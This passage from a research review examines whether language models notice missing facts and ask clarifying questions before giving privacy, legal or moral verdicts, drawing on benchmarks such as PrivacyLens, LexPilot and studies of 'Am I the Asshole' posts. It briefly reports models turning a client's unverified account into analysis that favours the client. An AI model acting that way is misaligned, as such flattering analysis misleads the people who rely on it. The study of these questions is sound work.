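| PrivacyLens | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 | 77 | 89 | 91 | 95 |
| PrivacyLens | GPT-4.1 | 80 | 83 | 93 | 93 | 97 |
| PrivacyLens | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75 | 74 | 85 | 91 | 95 |
| ConfAIde | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 84 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
| ConfAIde | GPT-4.1 | 86 | 85 | 88 | 91 | 95 |
| ConfAIde | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85 | 84 | 88 | 90 | 94 |

*F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall, out of 100) with the neutral question, from Yi and colleagues. The three middle columns of scores are averages over all details of that kind.*

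Filling in the assumption about consent worked best for five of the six pairs of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4.1 on ConfAIde, where it worked best to fill in whether the sender had permission to share. The paper's headline gains, up to 13.3 points in precision and 22.3 points in recall, both come from adding consent for Gemini on PrivacyLens.

| Added detail | Precision, PrivacyLens | Recall, PrivacyLens | Recall, ConfAIde |
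|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | +13.3 | +22.3 | +13.3 |
| How private the information is | +10.9 | +20.9 | +11.9 |
| The platform's safety rules | +11.5 | +20.7 | +4.1 |
| Earlier practice between the parties | +11.0 | +17.8 | +10.4 |
| Whether such sharing is standard | +11.2 | +16.6 | +6.3 |
| Suitability of the channel | +12.8 | +15.4 | +1.9 |
| Purpose | +9.7 | +12.5 | +1.5 |
| Sender's permission to share | +11.5 | +10.7 | +13.0 |
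| Recipient's permission to receive | +10.4 | +7.9 | +2.6 |

*Change in percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Yi and colleagues. Its precision on ConfAIde was already 100%.*

The details also reduced the effect of prompt wording. On PrivacyLens, asking Gemini to consider privacy norms lowered its F1 by 21 points without details about consent and by 7 points with them.

### The writer knew the answer

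These gains are weaker evidence for clarifying questions than they seem, because no user answered anything and the model that wrote the details knew which verdict they should support. Its instructions named a topic, such as consent, and a direction, which was "more appropriate" for examples labelled appropriate and "more inappropriate" for the rest. For the insurance agent, the model added that the clients had not agreed to this way of sharing. The researchers limited additions to ten words and banned words that would reveal the verdict, such as "sensitive" and "unethical", but a statement that the clients had not agreed also reveals it. A judge that read only the sentence about consent could get most examples right.

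The neutral details avoid this problem, but they barely helped. Honest answers could still be useful. The researchers chose these details because they had no bearing on the verdict, while a real answer about consent often would, and it might support either verdict.

Camber also leaves out cases where the answer to a question changes the correct verdict, which are the cases where asking matters most. Yi and colleagues excluded details that contradicted the original label because they would no longer have known the correct verdict. If the insurance agent's coworker really is covering for her, the right verdict changes to "share it", but no Camber example includes such a change. The labels on the bare descriptions are default judgments, and some of the "errors" that the added details removed came from reasonable guesses that the facts were different.

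The experiment shows that models use a decisive fact when they have one, whether it favours sharing or not. It also produced a useful list of things to ask about, with consent at the top. The list may be more reliable than a model's explanation of any single verdict. Details that matched the assumption a model had stated for an example corrected its errors about as often as details on other topics did. The researchers suspect that the stated reasons don't reflect how the model reached its verdict. The result could also be explained by the fact that every added detail pointed to the correct answer, whatever its topic.

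### What people leave out of a legal question

A court's ruling is a firmer label than one from a dataset, and it comes with a written account of the facts. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Chinese civil judgments to test whether language models ask laypeople for the facts that decide their cases.

They first checked how often people omit such facts. Sixteen undergraduates, half of them law students, each read the claims and facts of 50 real cases for two minutes per case, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory as if they were the plaintiff. Legal experts had marked two essential details in every case. The students without legal training included 68.1% of these details and the law students 86.6%. At least one detail was missing from 44% of the first group's 400 consultations and 21% of the law students' 400. Real plaintiffs wouldn't forget their own dispute after two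 minutes, but they might leave things out for other reasons, such as embarrassment, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

The researchers then gave the incomplete consultations to three models and had another model sort the replies.

| Reply | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that essential information is missing | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Gives advice for different possible facts | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
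| Gives general advice that ignores the gap | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
| Predicts the outcome outright | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

*Replies to consultations that lacked an essential detail, from Zhang and colleagues.*

Replies in the second row are close to conditional verdicts, and at least show the user what the outcome depends on. Replies in the last two rows, 60–68% of the total, don't show this. In one case, a man had taken a neighbour's sheep after her flock ate his crops. The police mediated and both sides signed a document. Days later she carried off 500 bundles of his cornstalks, and he asked if he could claim their value. Kimi-K2.5's reply was that he could "absolutely sue", although he hadn't said whether the document gave her the cornstalks.

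### Verdicts before and after questions

For the benchmark itself, the researchers turned 432 judgments into pairs of consultations, one complete and one without the decisive details. The judgments cover 36 kinds of dispute, from divorce to construction contracts. Ten models did three tasks:

1. They decided whether a consultation contained enough information. Claude Opus 5 did best overall, but still asked for more in 39% of the complete cases and gave a premature prediction in 16% of the incomplete ones.
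2. They asked for the missing detail, with two attempts. Claude Opus 5 asked at least one relevant and answerable question in 74% of cases, again the best result. Questions about sums of money went worst.
3. They predicted whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each of the plaintiff's claims.

The third task measures a model's accuracy after its questions are answered. Each model predicted the outcome from the incomplete consultation, again after asking a simulated user up to three questions, and finally from the complete consultation. The score is a version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the court. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" carries four times the penalty of confusing either with "partly supported".

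| Model | No questions | Own questions | Off-target questions | Targeted questions | Complete facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.386 | 0.557 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.373 | 0.532 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.303 | 0.488 | 0.592 |
| Average of all ten | 0.350 | 0.390 | – | – | 0.510 |

*Agreement with the court's rulings, from Zhang and colleagues.*

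Asking clarifying questions made verdicts more accurate for eight of the ten models. The average gain across all ten was 0.041, about a quarter of the 0.16 that complete facts would have added. Claude Opus 5 achieved 40% of the possible gain.

The targeted and off-target columns come from a separate experiment. The researchers showed each model the decisive facts and had it write questions that would either uncover them or avoid them. The same model then predicted the outcome from the resulting dialogue alone. Even when the questions uncovered the facts, models scored about 0.1 lower than with a complete consultation, so they predict less well when they have to piece a case together from a conversation.

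The off-target result is more surprising, because irrelevant answers should in theory do no harm. After three rounds of irrelevant questions, every model's verdicts were less accurate than if it had asked nothing. The experiment doesn't show why. A model that has already asked several questions may treat the case as fully investigated, or the extra material may distract it.

### Answers that a court has already checked

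LexPilot's simulated user answers from the facts that the court established after hearing both sides, whereas a real plaintiff knows only one side. The researchers also tried two less helpful simulated users, one who was vague at first and one who gave a wrong or incomplete answer and then corrected it. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.518 to 0.478 with the first and 0.450 with the second. All three models tested with these users still did better than with no questions. But both users eventually told the truth if the conversation lasted long enough, so these tests didn't cover a user who sticks to a false story.

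In *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark of 461 Chinese and American cases, simulated clients answer from what the party believed or alleged, while the scoring relies on the court record. The two conflict on more than two thirds of the facts in an average case. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.562 out of 1 for the legal reasoning in the memo it wrote after the interview. Models often turned a client's unverified account into analysis that favoured the client, and they did worse with clients who were deferential or reluctant to talk.

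People who want a verdict on their own conduct resemble these clients more than they resemble LexPilot's user. If 30 of 100 people who read a partner's messages had permission and half of the other 70 falsely claim they did, a system that accepts every answer as true would judge 65 cases correctly, while one that condemns everyone without asking would judge 70 correctly. In a test with honest simulated users, the first system would judge all 100 correctly.

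### What counts as accuracy for a moral verdict

LexPilot can score a prediction against a court's ruling, but nobody has the authority to rule on whether it was wrong to read a partner's messages. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that a benchmark for ethical correctness is impossible, partly because it would have to assume an answer to the disputed question of whether moral truths are objective. They recommend measuring agreement with values instead, and stating whose values they are.

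The choice of reference can greatly change how accurate a model appears. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2's decisions matched people's quick verdicts on 80% of dilemmas and their considered verdicts on 81%, but matched the option that was best for the person described on only 30%.

Privacy researchers have tried several standards for judging accuracy. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024) relied on eight raters, but an established norm overrode them where one applied. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, scored an agent against each user's own earlier decisions. If a user had agreed to give a bank their full social security number, the agent could infer that giving it part of the number was fine too. It referred cases to the user when no earlier decision settled them.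 Using the user's own decisions makes sense when the information belongs to the user, but it would be a poor standard for the partner's messages, because the person asking would be setting the rules for how they may treat someone else.

Researchers can test whether clarifying questions help without knowing which verdict is morally correct. They can compare a judge's verdict on the short description with its verdicts after an answer and on the full story. If the answer moves the verdict closer to the one on the full story, it supplied information that mattered to that judge. This comparison doesn't show whether the judge's values are good, but asking for more details about the situation couldn't correct those values anyway.

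On its own, though, this measure rewards systems that never change their verdicts. A system that condemns everyone gives the same verdict on the short description and the full story, so it scores perfectly without asking anything. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) similarly distinguishes verdicts that stay the same when the options change order from verdicts that hold up when a user's account is slanted. A test therefore also needs verdicts from people who have read the full story, which again raises the question of whose verdicts to use.

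Researchers can avoid part of that problem by starting with cases on which most people agree once they know all the relevant facts. Such cases seem to be common. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models reached the same verdict on 79 of 100 scenarios, and philosophers also dispute most of the other 21, such as torturing someone to find a ticking bomb. Models may share mistakes, so agreement among people would be a better way to choose cases. Where people remain divided, researchers could compare the probability the system gives each verdict with the share of people who hold it.

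### What a direct test would need

No study described so far puts these pieces together for moral verdicts. The closest model for one comes from workplace software. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect limits on what they may do, includes 28 tasks in several versions. One change flips only the fact that decides whether an action is allowed. Another hides that fact, and two more alter names and other details that shouldn't matter. The same design would work for the partner's messages:

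| Version | Added to "I read my partner's messages" | A good system |
|---|---|---|
| Fact present, favourable | She had asked me to find an address in them. | Excuses without asking |
| Fact present, unfavourable | She had told me never to touch her phone. | Condemns without asking |
| Fact hidden | Nothing | Asks, then gives the verdict that fits the answer |
| Irrelevant change | It was a Tuesday, and her phone is blue. | Treats the case as if nothing had been added |

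*An illustration of the design, not taken from a study.*

The first two rows would show whether the system asks needless questions and whether the fact changes its verdict. The version that hides the fact needs both possible answers in realistic proportions, since an equal split could make the question look more useful than it is.

The test would have to keep the prompt's format fixed, since *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing only the format changed 35.2% of moral verdicts. It would also need a comparison with irrelevant questions, because LexPilot's results suggest that a longer conversation can change verdicts by itself. Always asking "why?" would be another useful comparison, since that rule did well against ClarifyDelphi.

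The hardest part is getting the answers. Researchers could recruit people to describe something they had really done, let the system question them, and get the facts separately from the other person involved. That would be slow, and many of those other people would refuse or remember things differently. An easier version could assign participants a role with a full set of facts and pay them a bonus for a favourable verdict. Some would then slant their answers, and the researchers could identify which ones by comparing them with the assigned facts.

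## Whether models notice that information is missing

Before a system can ask about a missing fact, it has to notice that the fact is missing. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and finds only three that test whether a model can tell when it needs more information. It names ClarifyDelphi as the clearest example. Most experiments can't test this, because 66 of the papers use a fixed set of cases and models usually get a single turn to reply. All but one of the papers ask for a verdict, so a model that always gives one is rarely at a disadvantage.

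### Five tasks

The same research group ran one of the few direct tests. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divided moral competence into five tasks. After reading a short story, or vignette, each respondent had to:

1. list up to five morally relevant features of the situation;
2. divide 100 points among them by importance;
3. explain why each one matters;
4. recommend an action;
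5. say what other information might be relevant.

The first experiment used 12 vignettes from published work. One was the Heinz dilemma, in which a man can't afford the drug that might save his dying wife. Six language models answered all 12, and 22 laypeople answered three each. The researchers picked the best of the four to six human answers to each vignette, so they compared the models with the best human answer rather than a typical one. They favoured people who gave detailed moral reasons over people who posed questions when asked for relevant features, and so may have passed over some of those most aware of what was missing.

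Another 590 people compared the answers two at a time and chose the better one for each task. From these choices, the researchers estimated a Bradley-Terry score for each respondent, which predicts how often raters will prefer one respondent's answers to another's:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

On a scale where laypeople score 0, DeepSeek V3 scored 0.22 for naming missing information, so raters would prefer its answer to a layperson's about 55% of the time. Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash also beat laypeople by similarly small margins. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 did not differ clearly from laypeople.

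### New cases with irrelevant details

Published vignettes usually include few irrelevant details and often use words such as "steal" or "lie" that signal a moral problem. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues took stories from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o remove the loaded words and bury the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. A moral philosopher chose the best 12.

In one scenario, Ethan visits a family that wants to adopt a cat. It is a warm day after rain, and a train passes. Boxes cover the floors, and the three children are thin and wear clothes with holes. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. A reader has to work out that the children matter more than the weather or the cat. The scenario leaves out useful facts, such as whether the children get enough to eat and whether anyone has already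 contacted social services.

The same six models answered, along with 22 laypeople and a group of professional philosophers, and 586 people rated the answers.

| Model | Relevant features, published cases | Relevant features, new cases | Missing information, published cases | Missing information, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – | 54% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% | 55% | – |
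| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – | 55% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% | 54% | Better than laypeople |

*How often raters would prefer the model's answer to the layperson's, calculated from the scores in Kilov and colleagues. A dash means that the paper reports no significant difference.*

On the new cases, only Gemini 1.5 Flash beat laypeople at naming missing information. The change was larger for relevant features, where four models had done better than laypeople and three now did worse. The philosophers did no better than laypeople on any of the five tasks.

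Gemini was worse than laypeople at picking out what mattered in a story but better at naming what else to find out, which suggests that a model can be good at one task without being good at the other. Some questions, such as "What do the other people involved want?", suit almost any story, and a model can list them without understanding the case. However, the experiments weren't designed to show how the tasks relate, and Kilov and colleagues note that differences in style may have swayed the raters.

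The two experiments are also hard to compare. The models couldn't have seen the new cases in training, and these cases had plainer wording and more irrelevant detail than the old ones. Most raters lived in North America in the first experiment and in Britain in the second. Both experiments also use laypeople as the zero point, so a model's score could fall because the selected human answers were better the second time.

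### Follow-ups on irrelevant detail

Several 2026 studies examine how well models handle irrelevant information. They mostly test the judgments models make from the facts given, not whether models notice that other facts are missing.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short, unrelated stories in front of moral questions. A positive story might describe a leisurely breakfast, and a negative one a drunk stranger who smells of urine and grabs your sleeve. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help a hit-and-run victim, the models chose between an action that follows a moral rule and one that breaks it.

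| Model | No story | Positive story | Neutral story | Negative story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 66.5 |

*Average probability of choosing the action that keeps the rule, in per cent, from Shaw and colleagues.*

The paper's headline figure, a drop of more than 30%, comes from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. About two thirds of that drop also appears with a neutral story, so most of it seems to come from the extra text rather than the unpleasant content. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, barely changed. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and letting them reason first reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In one case, Qwen3-4B reasoned from an unrelated story about an untidy roommate that the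 user might be in a bad mood. It filled a gap in the description with a guess based on irrelevant text, when it could have treated the user's motive as unknown.

Larger and newer models did well in a test by some of the researchers behind the 2025 experiments. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 vignettes. The models did this once with each vignette alone and again with added noise, which was either one of Shaw and colleagues' stories, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. Software measured how similar in meaning the two lists were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the models, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated vignettes. Noise often changed the number of features a model listed, but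 it seems to have changed their content much less.

This contradicts the earlier drop less directly than it might seem, because the 2025 experiments compared models with people, while the new test compares each model with itself. A model could give stable lists that are still worse than a layperson's. The researchers acknowledge that a model giving the same generic list for every case would look perfectly stable. They also favoured vignettes with plenty of moral vocabulary, which probably made the relevant facts easier to spot than in the second of the 2025 experiments, which used stories without it.

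The similarity measure is also too coarse to show whether a model noticed one decisive fact. If the situation is that someone read a partner's messages, "privacy, trust and consent" and "privacy, trust and curiosity" would probably count as very similar, although only the first list includes consent, which settles the verdict.

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) object to using people as the standard at all, because people reasonably disagree about values. They instead tested whether nine models behaved consistently as agents in three workplace scenarios. In one, an agent detects a chemical leak and an engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. Rewording a scenario without changing its morally relevant facts shifted how often a model took the action in question by up to 99 percentage points.

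In some versions, the researchers added the fact that resolves the dilemma, such as the manager's permission, and the models never had to seek it. The researchers scored only whether the agent intervened, so an agent that asked the manager for approval would have received the same score as one that ignored the leak.

### Naming gaps without a prompt

Kilov and colleagues told every respondent to say what other information might be relevant, so their results show how well models name gaps on request, but not whether they would ask when someone simply wants a verdict. The raters judged only the text of the answers, and nobody supplied the missing facts, so a plausible but useless request could score as well as one whose answer would have changed the recommendation. The six models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are several generations old.

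Newer models also list more considerations when asked for a list. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reanalysed *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which experts wrote criteria for a good analysis of each of 1,000 moral cases. On a sample of 100 cases, three leading models' ordinary answers scored 68–72% of the available points. When the same models wrote their own criteria for judging an answer, their lists covered 84–89% of the experts' criteria. For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 54% and 86%. Models thus seem to leave out many considerations that they can produce on request, and the same may be true of missing facts.

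*MoReBench* mainly tests how models reason about the facts in a case, but some of its criteria concern unstated assumptions. Zhu and Lazar looked at the criteria that only the models or only the experts listed. Separating fact from assumption was the subject of 371 of the models' unmatched criteria (6.5%) and 55 of the experts' (2.2%). For example, in a case about a journalist deciding whether to write about a band whose singer faces new allegations, GPT-5.4 included the criterion that a good answer should recognise that the facts are incomplete while the investigation continues. This doesn't show that GPT-5.4 would apply the criterion in its own answers.

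Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the experts' criteria were too narrow. They had language models rewrite 44% of the criteria, which raised the average score from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the new versions require less. In a case about a drug user with worrying symptoms, the original criterion required the answer to say that if this is a panic attack and not the effect of contaminated drugs, calming techniques will help more. The new one requires the answer to acknowledge that the cause is uncertain and to weigh calming techniques against the chance of an emergency. An answer can now earn the points without saying what to do if it is a panic attack.

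Models often settle on one reading of a situation when they aren't asked to point out missing information. *What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 short social situations to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash and asked for an interpretation. In one, a supervisor has been cold in two meetings for no obvious reason, and the employee asks if they are overthinking it. The instructions described the situation as ambiguous, but only 9 of the 72 replies kept the uncertainty open. In the other 63, the model favoured one interpretation while using words such as "maybe", so counting cautious words would be a poor way to measure whether a model has noticed that information is missing.

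That figure of 9 probably makes the models look worse than they were. A reply counted only if none of its recommendations presupposed one reading of the situation. When a user wondered whether a friend had forgotten a debt or was avoiding it, Gemini suggested a gentle conversation to clear up the ambiguity. Yuan and colleagues counted this as settling the matter too early, even though talking to the friend is how the user would find out. The missing fact in these situations is usually what another person thinks, which the user can't supply, so a clarifying question would often get only another guess. The study is also small, used a single coder, and concerns interpretation and advice, not moral verdicts. Its models date from March 2025 or earlier, but the newer models tested on Chinese legal consultations also rarely said that an essential fact was missing.

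Shaw and colleagues' study contains one small test on moral verdicts. For 250 posts from "Am I the Asshole", the instructions offered the models five possible answers, including INFO, the forum's label for too little information. None of the four models gave INFO an average probability above 0.05%, with or without a distracting story. The posts average more than 2,000 characters, though, so many of them probably gave enough detail for a verdict.

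## Verdicts and abstentions on "Am I the Asshole" posts

Shaw and colleagues' test of the INFO label covered only 250 posts from "Am I the Asshole". Larger studies of the forum show how often people and models use the label, and how much a model's instructions affect how readily it gives a verdict.

### The five labels

People post a description of a conflict in their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with one of five labels:

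- YTA ("you're the asshole"): the poster is at fault.
- NTA ("not the asshole"): the other party is at fault.
- ESH ("everyone sucks here"): both are at fault.
- NAH ("no assholes here"): nobody is at fault.
- INFO ("not enough info"): the poster has left out details that would determine the verdict.

Users vote comments up or down, and the label in the highest-scoring comment becomes the forum's official verdict. INFO is the only label commenters can use without judging anyone. A commenter who uses it can say what information is missing, and the poster can reply in the thread.

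### How often people and models choose INFO

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, collected 10,826 posts from October 2022 to March 2023. They gave seven language models each post and the forum's definitions of the labels, and told them to choose a label and explain the choice in a paragraph.

| Judge | NTA | YTA | INFO |
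|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 76.4% | 17% | about 2% |
| GPT-4 | 75.0% | 12.7% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% | – |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% | – |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79.2% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | 11.3% |

*Share of posts given three of the five labels, from Sachdeva and van Nuenen. For Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 Bison, the other two columns leave less than 5% for INFO, ESH and NAH together.*

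Mistral's high INFO figure is weak evidence that it noticed missing facts. It also gave three quarters of the posts ESH or NAH, and the researchers found that it often focused on whether it was fair to call anyone an "asshole". GPT-4, whose verdicts came closest to those of Reddit users, almost never chose INFO.

In one post, for example, an 18-year-old with social anxiety asked her sibling to go into a shop and buy her an emergency contraceptive pill, and the sibling told her to get it herself. The post doesn't mention whether she got the pill, although the refusal is much more serious if she didn't. Between them, the top comment and the seven models used every one of the five labels except INFO. The post isn't typical, because the researchers picked it partly for how much the verdicts varied.

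The 2% figure for Reddit users understates how often people want more information, because it counts only posts where an INFO comment got the highest score. Once a poster has answered the question, later readers can vote for a definite verdict instead. A commenter can also give a verdict and ask a question in the same comment. *How Well Do You Know Your Audience?* (2021), a study of how to generate questions for particular readers, collected 331,345 likely clarifying questions on 61,857 of the forum's posts, or more than five per post. The average for the whole forum may be lower, since the dataset was built to study questions and may leave out posts that attracted none.

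Researchers often discard the INFO label. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) excludes INFO posts from its analysis. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) puts model replies that only ask for information in the same "other" category as refusals. Sachdeva and van Nuenen left INFO out when they compared agreement among models with agreement among Reddit users, because both groups rarely used it. They also recorded some refusals as INFO, though refusals made up less than 0.1% of replies.

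### Rewriting the posts

In March 2026 the same two researchers published *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, which tests how easily verdicts change. They used 2,939 newer posts of at least 1,000 characters each and four models: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Another model rewrote every post in 11 ways that were meant to leave the conflict unchanged. The researchers also varied the instructions on a smaller sample.

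| What changed | Example | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The same post, judged three times | 8.3% |
| A small detail | "The weather that day was unusually warm for the season" | 7.5% |
| A persuasive sentence | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The viewpoint | "The main person" instead of "I" | 24.3% |
| Place of the instructions | In the system message instead of the user's message | 22.5% |
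| Order of the reply | Explanation before label | 22.8% |
| No instructions | Only the post | 55.0% |

*Average over four models, from van Nuenen and Sachdeva. The first row is the share of posts on which three runs did not all agree. The last three rows cover 100 posts with their original wording.*

Small edits changed verdicts no more often than rerunning the model did, but retelling the story from another viewpoint changed about a quarter of them. The researchers acknowledge that retelling can subtly alter how intentional an act seems, so a few of these changes may be reasonable.

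One of the small edits, removing a sentence, flipped 7.9% of verdicts. The rewriting model had instructions to remove only background that the conflict didn't depend on. In one case it cut the narrator's age, height and weight. None of the 11 changes removed a fact that decided the verdict, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would detect that such a fact was missing.

Some of the persuasive sentences add a new fact about the other party that a judge could reasonably take into account, such as "They've done this kind of thing before." Others, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here," only report the narrator's opinion. The researchers replaced "Am I the asshole?" with that second sentence in a post by someone whose girlfriend gets severe anxiety from caffeine. She had asked for a cup of Earl Grey, and the narrator had tried to nudge her out of it. Three of the four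 models blamed nobody in the original post, but three of the four blamed the narrator after the change.

A clarifying question might have steadied the verdict in that case. The nudge was a favour if the girlfriend had asked for help giving up caffeine, but an intrusion if she had asked the narrator to stop commenting. Verdicts that blamed nobody or everyone were generally the least stable, flipping in 54.0% and 50.6% of cases respectively, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed only the other party. Rewriting a post also flipped the verdict more often when a model's verdict on that post varied between runs. A system could use that variation as a simple signal that it should ask a question, though, like disagreement between models, it can also come from a conflict of values.

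### Forced choice and free-form replies

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested different instructions on 1,200 texts, 100 of them original posts and the rest rewritten ones. The standard format was a forced choice in which the model picked one of the five labels and then explained it. Two variants kept the labels, but one asked for the explanation first and the other moved the instructions to the system message, the part of a prompt that normally sets a model's role. In the free-form version, the model received only the post.

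Four models responded to 100 original posts in each format, giving 400 replies per format. They gave no verdict in 84 free-form replies (21.0%), compared with 1 (0.2%) when they had to explain before choosing a label and 8 (2.0%) when the instructions were in the system message. Verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% in the standard format to 9.2% in free-form replies.

Abstention alone can't explain the 29-percentage-point drop in blame. Even if every free-form reply without a verdict had replaced one that blamed the narrator, at least 8 points would have gone to verdicts that spread the blame or put it elsewhere. Across all 1,200 texts, 775 verdicts switched from blaming the narrator to clearing them when the instructions were removed, and only 100 switched the other way. The researchers describe the free-form replies as mostly supportive, with practical advice and soft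 judgments.

The percentages don't describe the forum as a whole, because the researchers sampled equal numbers of posts from four groups, defined by whom GPT-4.1 had blamed. In the full set of posts, more than half of all verdicts blamed the other party. The researchers also left out posts that GPT-4.1 had labelled INFO, so the 0.2% and 2.0% may be slightly too low. The comparison between formats is more reliable because the same models judged the same posts in each format.

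Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use the term "moral scaffolding" for the way labels and instructions shape a verdict. They suggest that models judge sternly in forced-choice tests because of the instructions, not by default. A committed verdict is therefore poor evidence that a model found the description sufficient, since it may have committed because it was given a list of labels. Free-form replies are no more likely to be right, since a model talking directly to the narrator may be lenient.

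Models that reasoned at length before answering were only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three forced-choice formats for 67.8% of texts without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it. DeepSeek's ordinary model did so for 58.6% of texts and its reasoning model for 61.3%.

### How the free-form replies were sorted

Free-form replies have no labels, so another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, assigned one to each. To check its labels, two people also labelled a sample that deliberately included many ambiguous replies. The sample had 59 replies after duplicates were removed. The two people agreed with each other on 67.8% of them, and the model agreed with one person on 47.5% and with the other on 55.9%.

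Many disagreements were about whether to label a reply "nobody is at fault" or "no verdict", the distinction that matters most here. The model labeled 40% of the sample "no verdict", while the two people labeled 15–19% that way. It seems to have treated hedged replies and gentle advice as abstentions. If it overcounted by the same factor in the main experiment, the true share of free-form replies without a verdict would be about 8–10% instead of 21.0%. This correction is rough because the checked sample contained unusually many borderline replies, but the corrected figure is still well above those for the two forced-choice variants.

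The fall in blame is more reliable. The two people agreed on 88.7% of cases when judging only whether a reply held the narrator at least partly responsible, and the model's labels closely matched theirs. But sorting errors must account for some of the 55% of verdicts that flipped when the instructions were removed.

### Abstaining is not asking

The study did not count clarifying questions. In the forced-choice formats, INFO meant that details were missing. For free-form replies to original posts, the sorting instructions used the same label for a reply that "only provides advice or summary without any moral judgment", and gave the example of a reply that declines to say what is right or wrong and suggests some communication strategies. The two sets of percentages therefore measure partly different things.

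For rewritten posts, the sorting instructions did mention requests for more information, but put them in one category with neutral and purely descriptive replies. A system that asks the right question and one that changes the subject would get the same label. Applied to the example of the partner's messages, the instructions would work roughly like this:

| Reply | Kind of reply | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
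| "Try talking to her about trust." | Abstention | No verdict |
| "Did she know you were reading them?" | Clarifying question | No verdict |
| "You were wrong. Did she know, though?" | Committed verdict with a question | Narrator at fault |
| "Fine if she had agreed, wrong if she had not." | Conditional verdict | None fits |

*An illustration based on the sorting instructions, not taken from the study.*

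*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) counted these behaviours separately, using general questions instead of moral ones. It recorded whether each free-form reply refused, answered or asked for clarification, and a reply could do more than one of these. Models typically answered more than 95% of the time, and 80–95% of replies contained only an answer. Clarifying questions were rare even when the user's question was ambiguous, although Claude models asked more than others. If models behave similarly with moral questions, few of the 84 free-form replies without a verdict would have asked for a missing fact.

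### Questions that nobody could answer

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* assumes that models "cannot interrogate missing context" and have to judge a dilemma as presented. That was true in its experiment, but the tests on Chinese legal consultations showed that language models can ask about missing context.

Every test in this experiment ended after one reply, so a model that chose INFO gave no verdict and never got an answer. Giving a verdict was therefore the sensible choice whenever a guess was better than no verdict. This makes the low rates of INFO weak evidence about what the same models would do in a conversation, and they can't show whether an answer would have changed a verdict or made it more stable. The researchers list multi-turn deliberation among the conditions that might alter their results.

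The forum could supply a better test, because some posters answer commenters' questions. Researchers could give a model the original post, let it ask a question, and reply with what the poster wrote in the thread. They could then compare the model's verdicts before and after the reply with those of readers who had seen both the post and the answer. The missing facts would be real, but the test would cover only questions that the poster had answered, and only from the poster's side.

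### Choosing who gets a kidney

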